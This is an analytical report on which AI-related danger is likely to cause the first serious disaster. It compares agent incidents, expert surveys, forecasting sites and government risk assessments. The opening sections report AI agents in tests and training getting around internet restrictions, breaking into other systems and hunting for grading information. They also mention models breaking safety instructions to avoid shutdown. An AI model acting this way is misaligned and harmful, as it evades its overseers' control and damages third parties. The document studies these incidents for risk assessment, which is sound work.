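The sceptics' best evidence is that the developers' usual safeguards were off. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, their tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. A reduction of that size would have left seven attackers instead of 700, and seven agents among tens of thousands might never have found one another. AISI also says there is no clear indication of similar behaviour outside tests.

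This is reassuring about the agents that customers use, but less so about the agents inside AI companies, which are often the most capable and which the companies have to run without some safeguards to learn what the models can do. The Next Web concludes from Anthropic's incidents that models aren't really escaping, and that the places where companies deliberately remove safeguards are less controlled than anyone had assumed. That conclusion bears on who is to blame, but it doesn't make a break-in from one of those places any less likely.

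The tests were also artificial because many of the tasks had no known solution. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. Most people would expect an agent in an ordinary job to have less reason to cheat.

But AISI saw the same conduct in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly. OpenAI traces its own trouble to May, when an agent in training couldn't open the links in an ordinary spreadsheet task and tried to get around its internet restrictions. Broken links and missing files are common in office work. Mythos 5 also doesn't seem to have attacked only because it thought its targets were part of a game. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that when AISI replayed the scenario, telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person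 did not lower the rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often.

The dispute over the lack of damage is mostly about how much a near miss should count as evidence. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on alert people, not on any technical barrier. OpenAI calls its own incident a "warning shot". *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, goes further and suggests it might be the last warning we get. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complains that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied (its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic).

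Other critics doubted Amodei's motives. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said the essay made a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with Amodei within hours that the industry should slow down and promised outside evaluators the same access to his company. A rival's agreement is some evidence that Amodei's concern is sincere, but it isn't conclusive, because OpenAI would also gain from limits on open-source models.

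A better objection to the view that agents will cause the first disaster is that a criminal or a government could tell a swarm to do anything it can do without instructions, and would choose the most damaging or profitable target. July's agents spent days inside a company full of valuable data and mainly sought information on how a test was graded. If everyone had access to equally capable agents, deliberate attacks would almost certainly reach $1 billion first.

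However, not everyone has equal access to the most capable agents. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used. AI companies will usually have the most capable agents months before criminals do, and during those months the only attacks such agents can carry out are unintended ones from inside a company. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of July's agents soon. Once they do, the advantage shifts towards people who want to cause harm, though some careless users will also give these models difficult tasks without checking what the models are doing.

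## How expert panels and forecasters rank the dangers

Most people who warn about one of these dangers work on it, which makes their forecasts hard to compare. Saeri and colleagues put 24 AI risks on one scale using a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and answered between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds.

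For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. Harm counts as catastrophic if it involves more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like privacy or democracy. The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and companies take no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, and each expert had to imagine what those efforts would be.

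| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The intervals show how much the panel's average might change with a different sample of similar experts. They overlap so much that the order of the top four risks means little. AI misalignment was close behind them at about 17%, falling to 9% with mitigations. Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%, including environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%), and none fell below 5%.

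### Likely to be catastrophic, or likely to come first?

Nobody asked the experts which disaster would come first, and we can't work out the order from their answers without knowing how often smaller disasters happen. Suppose engineered viruses have a 20% chance of killing a million people by 2030 but never cause smaller disasters, while faulty control systems have a 5% chance of killing a million but also kill 50 people about once a year. Viruses would rank higher in the survey, but control systems would almost certainly cause the first serious disaster.

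The categories are also too broad. "Weapons and cyberattacks" combines hacking with biological, chemical, nuclear and autonomous weapons, so readers can't use the 21% to compare the risk of a blackout with the risk of an epidemic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and say that finer categories would have made the survey too long. A military error like the strike on Minab would fit at least as well under "overreliance and unsafe use", which ranked only 20th by severity, as under "weapons and cyberattacks".

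Different experts also rated different risks, because they answered only for fields they knew. 84 specialists rated weapons and cyberattacks, and 34 rated environmental harm. Both groups estimated a 12% chance of catastrophe with mitigations. It seems more likely that people who specialise in AI's environmental effects are unusually worried about them than that the two risks are equally dangerous.

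The whole panel was also asked to choose the three risks that concerned them most, which avoided this problem. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, picked by 26.8% of experts, compared with 21.6% for dangerous capabilities. This is better evidence that experts as a group put deliberate attacks first, though it measures concern, which depends on severity as well as likelihood.

### Could 18 risks really be this likely?

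If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and they were independent, the chance of at least one by 2030 would be

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%

The real averages imply a combined probability of at least 93% if the risks are independent, using the table's figures for the top five risks, 10% for the next 13 and 5% for the remaining six. Saeri and colleagues do not make this claim. They didn't ask for the combined probability, and they expect catastrophes to be correlated.

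If the risks are correlated, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be much lower. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI advances dangerously fast. If it does, each of the 18 risks has a one-in-three chance of causing a catastrophe, and if it doesn't, none can. Each risk still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is only about 30%.

A single event can also count under several risks. An AI-assisted biological attack, which already fits two categories, would arguably belong under competitive dynamics too if a company had rushed out the model the attackers used. Peter Slattery, who co-wrote the study, calls competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. If the categories overlapped completely, the combined chance would be no higher than the largest single figure,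 21.5%. The survey is therefore consistent with almost any combined chance above that.

Overlap can explain the 85%, but not why one category alone gets 21%. That figure is high partly because the catastrophic level doesn't require a disaster in the ordinary sense. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, listed ten types of harm and told experts to use whichever was most severe, so each risk had ten ways to reach the top level. Harm could also build up gradually. One expert argued that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year, or over $100 billion in five years. Another pointed out that a million software engineers each losing a year's pay of $100,000 would count as a catastrophe, even if society as a whole was better off.

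Press coverage left out this distinction. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* gave a roughly 20% chance that AI would either acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm on a scale "that could kill millions". It defined a catastrophic outcome as "an event".

The published figures are also averages, which a few very worried people can raise a lot. If eight experts in ten said 5% and the other two said 85%, the average would be 21%, although most of the panel thought a catastrophe unlikely. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about how many points to put on the catastrophic level. The five-level scale may have added to the problem, since someone with no idea what to expect might put 20 points on each level.

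The panel may also have been more worried than other experts. Only about a fifth of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey, and others nominated themselves. People who worry about AI are probably more willing to answer a long questionnaire about its dangers. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

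When Slattery (2026) announced the results in the forum post *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a reader named Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk and not only AI. If they barely changed, AI might not have added much danger, and experts might associate it with every risk only because it is becoming part of everything. The Delphi study can't test this because its questions covered only AI.

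Poor calibration probably explains some of the 21%, but the survey alone isn't enough to tell how much. It would help to know how people with a record of accurate forecasts answer similar questions.

### What forecasting sites expect

Saeri and colleagues say their results are broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms, "within an order of magnitude". That is a loose standard, since it would count an estimate of about 2% as consistent with one of 21%.

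The clearest forecasting question with a known answer comes from Metaculus, a site that scores users on the accuracy of their forecasts. In May 2023, users dschwarz and will_aldred posted *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country…*, which asked whether people would widely blame an AI cyberattack for such a disaster before 2025. The 84 forecasters put the chance at 1% or less, and the question resolved No.

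They were right not to expect such an attack, but one correct answer is weak evidence of good calibration. If the true chance had been 10%, the answer would still have been No nine times out of ten. The question was also narrow. CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024 cost more than five times the required amount, but it did not count because it was neither an attack nor the work of AI. At a constant rate, a 1% chance over those 19 months would come to about 3% over five years, far below the Delphi panel's 21%. But AI models have become much better at hacking since 2023, so there is little reason to assume a constant rate.

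Metaculus forecasters were much more pessimistic about longer periods. In late 2025 they gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would kill at least 100 people or cost at least $1 billion before 2032. They gave a 40% chance that one would kill at least 1,000 people or cost at least $200 billion.

These numbers are surprising given the resolution rules. According to *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, an online comparison of forecasts, the AI system must behave unexpectedly, and harm doesn't count if a person ordered it or if it resulted from negligence, such as failing to monitor the system. These rules would exclude nearly every attack by criminals or terrorists. They might also exclude a disaster that began like July's break-in at Hugging Face, since OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring software on those tests. Some forecasters may have answered the headline question without considering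 the exclusions.

Manifold, where people bet mostly with play money, had a question with a threshold closer to the Delphi study's. Its users gave a 32% chance that AI would cause a million deaths or $100 billion in damage before 2030, with misuse included. This is close to the 30% in the correlated example above, but Manifold's estimates are unreliable when few people bet. At the time of the comparison, its users gave a 56% chance to an AI disaster killing at least 10,000 people before 2029 and a 55% chance to one killing at least 1,000. These can't both be right, because any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000. Each of those two questions had fewer than 15 traders.

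### A panel that compared the domains

The survey evidence closest to a direct answer comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked for the chance of an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public.

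The panel was also asked where such an event would come from.

| Position | Expected source | Domain |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answers | Errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure; cyberattacks | Software and control systems; cyber |
| Next | Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems | Military |
| Lower group | Transport accidents; deliberate use of AI as a weapon | Mostly software and control systems; biological and others |

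Deliberate weaponization, which would include most biological attacks, is in the lower group here, while weapons are near the top of the Delphi ranking. These results are compatible because a biological attack could be one of the most likely ways for AI to kill a million people and still be an unlikely cause of the first 50 deaths. Biosecurity experts' forecast of a 0.3% chance of a very deadly man-made epidemic in 2028 is consistent with a low position in this list.

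Market failures and agents acting against their instructions are not among the panel's common answers. The survey closed on June 10, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so forecasters might give agents more weight now. The ranking reflects how often forecasters expected each source and doesn't give a separate probability for each domain.

The NotPetya worm cost only about a tenth of the $100 billion threshold, so a cyberattack would nearly always have to kill people to count. Cyberattacks still ranked near the top. Under this report's $1 billion threshold, cyberattacks and software failures would probably move further ahead of military errors, which tend to kill people without destroying billions of dollars' worth of property.

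Assuming that the event happens, both the panel's experts and its superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031 and even odds by 2035. Multiplying the medians for whether and when it happens gives an overall chance by 2031 of roughly 16% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. The insiders who expect a major event by October 2027 are far more alarmed.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the other forecasts. Any event that meets Metaculus's threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage also meets LEAP's, so Metaculus's 40% should be lower than LEAP's estimate for about the same period. Instead it is more than twice as high, even though Metaculus counts only malfunctions. The Delphi panel's 21% for a single category is also higher than LEAP's figure for all AI-driven events, probably in large part because the Delphi scale counts gradual and intangible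 harm. Within LEAP, superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than specialists about an event of this size, so the usual explanation that specialists are more alarmist doesn't work there.

LEAP's near-term figures look low given the Minab strike, which happened three months before the survey and killed about three times as many people as the threshold requires. A forecaster who blamed AI for the strike would presumably expect something similar well before 2031. Most of the panel seem to have thought either that AI wasn't the cause or that nobody could establish that it was.

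LEAP's experts also estimated the risk of catastrophe from all causes, which partly answers Grilo. These catastrophes were much larger, killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert puts the chance of one by 2100 at 15% from all causes and 10% from AI. If progress is slow, the chance from AI is 2%, and experts attribute about 30% of the total risk to AI, which implies a total of very roughly 7%. Experts therefore expect rapid progress to about double the total risk, so they can't just be relabelling old risks as AI risks. But some argued that AI is becoming so involved in everything that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, which is close to what Grilo suspected.

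The panel's forecasts for cybercrime are less dramatic. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses in 2025. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion, about 50% more, if it progresses rapidly. In the survey by Halstead and Righetti, the estimated chance of a worm costing $10 billion or more roughly tripled if AI gave ordinary hackers elite tools. The scenarios differ, but the answers suggest that AI could raise the risk of one enormous attack much faster than it raises the yearly cost of cybercrime. The FBI's totals could therefore look fairly normal until shortly before a disaster.

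## How governments and international bodies rank the dangers

Governments assess dangers mainly to decide what to prepare for, so they seldom try to predict which disaster will come first. None of the six official assessments that deal with the dangers of AI ranks AI-caused disasters by likelihood. Britain's risk register comes closest, because it estimates the chance of specific events such as a pandemic or an attack on a water company. But it doesn't estimate how much AI adds to each risk.

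### Britain's scores

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on July 14, is the public version of a classified assessment. It lists 87 risks and eight linked scenarios, most of them scored from one to five for likelihood and again for impact. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains the method. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes, and panels of outside experts challenge it. The impact score is based on the most severe of seven kinds of harm, which include harm to people, the economy and essential services.

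The register's likelihood scores are hard to compare because they cover different periods. Officials estimate the chance of accidents and natural hazards over five years, but they use two years for cyberattacks and other malicious acts because those threats change faster. A 5–25% chance over five years is about 1–6% a year, while the same range over two years is about 2.5–13% a year. The same score therefore implies that a cyberattack is more than twice as likely as an accident in any given year.

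A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen is among the register's highest-scoring risks, with a catastrophic impact and a likelihood of 5–25%. That estimate covers diseases of any origin, so it is weak evidence about the risk from AI. Biosecurity experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the chance of a very deadly human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%. If the two estimates are roughly comparable, people would cause about 5–30% of the pandemics the register covers, and AI would play a part in only some of those.

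The register is more informative about infrastructure. The government has raised the impact rating of its main water supply failure scenario, an accident, to catastrophic after finding that essential services would suffer much more than it had thought. In a new scenario, hackers spread destructive software through a water company's operational technology, leaving the company unable to see or control its equipment. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, the government gives this attack a likelihood of 5–25% but only a moderate impact. Officials therefore expect the worst plausible accident at a water company to do much more harm than the worst plausible cyberattack on one.

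Even a moderate event could be a serious disaster as defined here. In the register, "moderate" covers up to 200 deaths, 400 casualties and hundreds of millions of pounds in costs. But the score is based on the most severe kind of harm, so an attack that disrupts services for months could also rate as moderate even if it kills few people or none. The words for likelihood can mislead too, since Infosecurity Magazine describes 5–25% as "highly unlikely", while the government's own guide calls it "high".

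Another new scenario is a large digital outage, based on the CrowdStrike failure of 2024. The government puts its likelihood anywhere from 1% to more than 25% and its impact between moderate and catastrophic. That range covers nine of the 25 boxes on the register's grid, so officials evidently have little idea how often such failures will happen or how bad they will be. This uncertainty matters a lot to the argument that the first disaster will be an accident.

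AI itself does not appear on the grid. The UK government treats it as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that wears away at the economy, security or way of life, and covers it separately in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025. Officials chose 26 such risks, reviewed the evidence on each and held workshops about possible futures. They gave no probabilities because they thought ordinary risk scores worked badly for problems that last decades. The section on AI lists the dangers that models might help people design biological weapons or run more sophisticated cyberattacks, along with concerns about jobs, bias and fraud, but does not rank them.

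Officials who update the register must consider how chronic risks such as AI make sudden emergencies worse, so AI should already influence the scores. The guide says, for example, that AI can make cyberattacks faster and let less skilled people carry them out. But readers can't tell whether AI raised a score from 4% to 6% or had no effect on it.

### What American intelligence puts first

The *Annual Threat Assessment* (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026), published in March, focuses on the coming year and has no scores. Analysts express their confidence in words such as "probably" and "almost certainly", which mean roughly 55–80% and 95–99% under American intelligence standards.

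The US intelligence report names organised crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist terrorism, competition between major powers and weapons of mass destruction as the top concerns for the American homeland. AI isn't on that list, although Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) described it as a major subtheme. In a section on technology, analysts note that armies have already used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions. They add that such uses need careful engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before armies adopt them widely.

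The assessment's order is partly political. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told the Senate's intelligence committee that the agencies followed the priorities in the president's National Security Strategy (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). She went further on AI than the written text, saying it would probably accelerate cyber threats and citing a case from August 2025 in which hackers used an AI tool to extort governments, hospitals and emergency services. The written sections on cyber threats and weapons of mass destruction don't mention AI.

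That cyber section still supports the view that a cyber disaster will come early. The agencies expect North Korea to keep taking at least $1 billion a year through cryptocurrency thefts and other financial crimes, even without help from AI. Gabbard put its cryptocurrency thefts in 2025 at about $2 billion. These are yearly totals, but a single theft has exceeded $1 billion at least twice.

### Three lists without a ranking

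The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and more than 100 other experts (2026), is the largest international review. Countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, asked for this series of reports. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated someone to its advisory panel. The independent experts decided the report's content.

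Experts reviewed published research on general-purpose AI and sorted the risks by how the harm comes about. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* summarises the categories as malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Systemic risks are slower changes, such as effects on jobs and on people's autonomy. The experts don't rank these risks or make specific policy recommendations, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*.

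The second review comes from a panel that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. Forty experts from every region, including some from the United States, China, Russia and Iran, wrote the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). It came out on July 1, and a full report will follow in 2027. The panel says the preliminary report covers only some of the most pressing opportunities and risks, and it does not score or rank them. Its members broadly agree with the text but do not necessarily endorse every point.

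The panel's chapter on security covers cyberattacks in the most detail. It describes how Anthropic's Mythos model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another that automated tests had missed after running the relevant code five million times. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, but 423 in April 2026 with help from advanced models. The chapter covers biological weapons much more briefly, mostly noting that AI might help private groups obtain them. The panel probably wrote more about cyberattacks because it could cite counts of flaws and repairs, while the evidence on biological attacks consists mainly of tests and forecasts.

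The European Union backs its list with a law, the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can comply. Companies that sign it must examine four dangers for every such model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for others. The code doesn't rank the four by likelihood, and each company sets its own limits for acceptable risk.

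| Assessment | Method | What it puts first | Domains in which it discusses AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, National Risk Register, July 2026 | Scores for likelihood and impact | Pandemic and water failure are among the highest | Mainly cyber |
| UK government, Chronic Risks Analysis, July 2025 | Evidence review and workshops, no probabilities | No ranking | Cyber, biological |
| U.S. Intelligence Community, March 2026 | Analysts' judgments in words | Crime, drugs, migration, terrorism, rival powers, weapons of mass destruction | Military, cyber |
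| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Evidence review | No ranking | Cyber, biological, software, agents |
| United Nations, July 2026 | Evidence review | No ranking | Cyber, biological, agents |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | List of risks that developers must assess | No ranking | Cyber, biological, agents |

Cyberattacks are the only danger that all six connect with AI. This is some support for expecting a cyber disaster first, but less than six independent opinions would be, because Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel and all these groups read much of the same research. A danger can also be on every list because it is familiar and well documented.

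### Why the official views differ

Ranking dangers by their worst case can give a different order from ranking them by likelihood. July's attacks on water utilities in Minnesota were a mild version of the attack in Britain's register, which could take several months to recover from. The register gives only the chance of the severe attack, which helps a government decide how many water tankers to keep ready. Estimating which disaster will happen first also requires knowing how many mild attacks occur for every severe one.

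Emergency planners also care less about causes than researchers do. A town without water needs tankers whether a hacker, a faulty update or an AI agent shut down the pumps. The UK government says it prepares for the consequences that many risks share, regardless of cause. A separate entry for AI would be strange in a document written for that purpose, because AI could cause almost any of the emergencies already in it. Bengio's group and the UN panel start from AI and ask what it could do, so AI looks much more central in their work.

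Military use gets far less attention than the evidence from Iran and Gaza justifies, largely because of what each body is allowed to study. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems made only for military purposes. The General Assembly restricted the UN panel to non-military uses, though separate UN talks deal with autonomous weapons. American intelligence agencies assess threats to the United States, so they don't cover an American missile that kills foreign children. The error in Minab may have been the first serious AI disaster, but errors like it have no obvious place in any of the six documents.

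The British guide says that the government leaves some highly sensitive areas out of the public register. The American assessment is the unclassified version of what the agencies know, and they offer officials more detail in private. Both governments may therefore rank military AI much higher in classified documents than in public ones. The closest thing to an escalating crisis in the British register is "nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies", which the guide lists among the most significant risks. The guide doesn't say whether AI affects that risk's score.

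Financial markets are missing from these lists because central banks and the Financial Stability Board already watch for trading failures, and other bodies have little need to. The UN panel mentions that novices might use AI for financial manipulation, but that is fraud, not a crash caused by trading systems that behave alike. The absence of market failures is therefore weak evidence that they are unlikely.

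### When loss of control became an official concern

The idea that people might lose control of AI systems entered official documents quickly. The British government discussed it in a paper for the Bletchley summit in October 2023. The declaration that 28 countries and the EU signed there in November mentioned "unintended issues of control", and the AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses similar words. The international expert group led by Yoshua Bengio covered loss of control in its interim report in May 2024 and in both full editions since. The first draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI included it in November 2024.

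American intelligence agencies are vaguer. Their phrase "AI autonomy" could mean either a drone that picks the wrong target or a model that resists its developers. Gabbard was more direct when she told senators that humans must stay in control of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". Neither she nor the written assessment estimated how likely this was or described how it could happen.

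The additions to Britain's risk register that the guide describes still don't include a loss-of-control scenario. In February 2026, Iqbal Mohamed, an independent member of Parliament, asked whether the next edition would include one. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Chronic Risks Analysis doesn't name loss of control either, though it warns that AI's progress could outpace safety measures. Meanwhile, the government's AI Security Institute was studying how models behave when they have the chance to break rules. The government takes the possibility of losing control seriously, but it hasn't defined it as an emergency with a rated likelihood and impact.

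There is a reasonable argument for leaving escaped AI agents out of the register. If an agent escaped its developer's control and damaged a power grid, the emergency would look much like a cyberattack, and the register already has several of those, so a separate entry might add little for planners. But the response could be quite different. Police or defenders can end a criminal gang's attack by stopping the gang, whereas stopping an agent may require its developer to shut down the computers it runs on, and the government would have to know whom to call.

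The international experts acknowledge how little they know. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, says that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it has a modest likelihood but deserves attention because it would be so severe. The United Nations panel wrote that developers lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems and that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions. Bengio made a similar point about catastrophic harm in a United Nations press release (2026). The lack of a guarantee is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show whether the chance of disaster is very small or large.

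The panel could cite laboratory tests in which models broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, but not the break-in at Hugging Face, which became public on July 16, two weeks after the panel's report and two days after Britain's register. All six assessments came out before that disclosure and the October cyberattacks. The panel calls this an "evidence dilemma", because governments that wait for clear evidence may get it too late to act. It plans to publish shorter briefs between its main reports, which should help.

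### Checking Britain's forecast from 2023

Before the Bletchley summit, the British government published *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025*, which is now old enough to check against events. The report rated digital risks, such as cybercrime and hacking, as both the most likely and the most damaging through 2025. It forecast that risks to politics and society, such as large-scale deception, would grow until they were just as significant, and that physical risks would rise as companies built AI into more equipment. It also forecast that AI would make existing dangers worse more often than it created new ones.

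The forecast was probably right about likelihood. Criminals used AI for hacking, as in the extortion case that Gabbard described. Political deception was common too. The United Nations panel cites researchers who found 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024, and it describes robocalls that used a head of state's cloned voice to discourage people from voting. Generative AI caused no known physical disaster in those years.

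The prediction that AI would mostly amplify existing dangers also looks accurate. Orange Cyberdefense's count of extortion cases supports it, since criminals were mostly committing the same kinds of crime as before, with some help from AI.

The claim about damage is much harder to judge because the forecast included no probabilities or sums of money, so almost any result could fit. AI doesn't seem to have been a substantial cause of any single digital loss above $1 billion by the end of 2025, including the CrowdStrike outage and the theft from Bybit. The deadliest use of AI in those years may have been the Israeli system for marking suspected militants in Gaza, which fell outside the forecast because it was military and didn't generate text or images.

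The forecasters also deserve only limited credit for naming the right domain. Someone who knew nothing about AI would have put digital risks first by ranking the dangers by how often they already happened. Predicting when AI would change what attackers could do would have been a harder test. The large jump in AI capability came after the forecast's end date. According to the United Nations panel, the best result on CyberGym, a test in which agents reproduce known software flaws, rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year.

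Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has since forecast that AI will "almost certainly" keep making parts of cyber intrusions more effective and efficient through 2027, according to Security On Screen's *UK critical systems at increased risk from ‘digital divide’*. The agency also expects a growing gap between organisations that can keep up with such attacks and those that can't. British analysts reserve "almost certainly" for chances of about 95% or more. They can be that confident because the forecast would be correct even if no attack caused close to $1 billion in damage.

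## What decides which danger strikes first

Hackers can get better for years without causing a disaster. To forecast disasters, we need the hazard rate, which is the expected number of disasters per year. It equals the number of serious attempts per year, times the share that succeed, times the share of successes that kill at least 50 people or cost at least $1 billion. Suppose hackers make 1,000 serious attempts on large organisations in a year, 3% of them succeed, and 1% of the successes do that much damage. The hazard rate is then 0.3. If one group a year attempts a biological attack, with a 5% chance of success and a 20% chance that a success kills at least 50 people, the rate is 0.01.

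People who disagree about the first disaster mostly disagree about six things that affect this product. The number of attempts depends on how many actors try, how quickly they can repeat a failed attempt, and how widely AI is already used. The success rate depends on how much skill and material the actors still need and how fast defenders adapt. The sixth is the size of a typical event. When nobody intends harm, an "attempt" is any occasion when an AI system could cause it, such as a planned air strike or a software update.

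### Six factors in six domains

In this table, 3 means a factor makes an early disaster more likely, and 1 means it makes one less likely. The scores are rough judgments, and a question mark means the evidence is thin.

| Domain | Actors or occasions | Skill and material in hand | Speed of repetition | Slowness of defence | AI already in use | Size of a typical event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
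| Cyber | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2? | 2? | 1 |
| Biological | 1? | 1 | 1 | 3? | 1 | 3? |
| Military | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Financial | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1? | 1 |
| Software and control systems | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3? | 2? |
| Autonomous agents | 2? | 3 | 3 | 2? | 2 | 1? |

The quantities underlying each row multiply, so adding up the row would be a mistake. If almost nobody attempts a biological attack, the rate stays low even if one success would kill thousands.

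The clearest difference between cyber and biology is the number of attackers. Orange Cyberdefense counted about 7,500 cases of cyber extortion in nine months, while one expert counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history. Even if she missed nine attacks in ten, the total would equal only about nine days of extortion cases. But past attackers didn't have AI, so the more important number is how many people would try with its help. The five suspicious biology cases that Anthropic reported all involved scientists. Amodei's argument about motive and ability would look much stronger if AI companies began to catch many untrained people making sustained attempts, and weaker if they caught almost none for several years.

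Few armies use AI to choose targets, but American forces hit 13,000 targets in Iran in a month. The rate at which militaries use AI for targeting therefore jumps when a war starts and is close to zero for most countries in peacetime.

An incident in August 2026 shows how easily a willing hacker can launch a large attack. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes how one person used a few hundred agents to attack a print-management program used by schools and offices. The agents ran on a cheap model that anyone can download. They wrote attacks for two flaws disclosed four days earlier and broke into their first real victim in less than four hours. The security firm GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries, half of them schools. For total losses to reach $1 billion, the average victim would have had to lose about $2.5 million, which is unlikely for a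 school.

The operator's skill is unknown, so the case doesn't show what a beginner could do. A trial like Active Site's, with moderately skilled hackers instead of laboratory beginners, would directly test GovAI's condition for a large rise in worm damage. In biology, the most useful test would be to repeat the laboratory trial with current models and have participants also join the separate stages together.

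Fast repetition makes up for a low success rate. Once the August campaign started in earnest, it compromised 11 organisations in 26 seconds. Active Site's beginners, by contrast, spent eight weeks on their tasks and mostly failed. If every attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hacker who makes 100 attempts a day succeeds about once a day, while someone who makes six a year waits about 17 years on average. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) similarly contrasts an autonomous drone that escapes control, which soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, with a software agent, which can copy itself and continue. Automated laboratories could eventually make repetition faster in biology too. The sign to look for is an AI agent that completes weeks of harmless but difficult virology in a real laboratory without human help.

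AI also has to be in use before it can cause an accident. Maven is in use, and AI writes a large share of new software, but banks and funds still give autonomous AI mostly low-risk work. In biology, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that scientists now acknowledge using language models almost as much as specialised AI tools. They use the models for tasks such as reviewing literature, writing and coding, none of which involves handling live samples. There is least evidence about power stations and factories, where operators may not know that they have AI. Logging every decision that AI makes or recommends would show how widely it is used and help investigators judge its role after a disaster.

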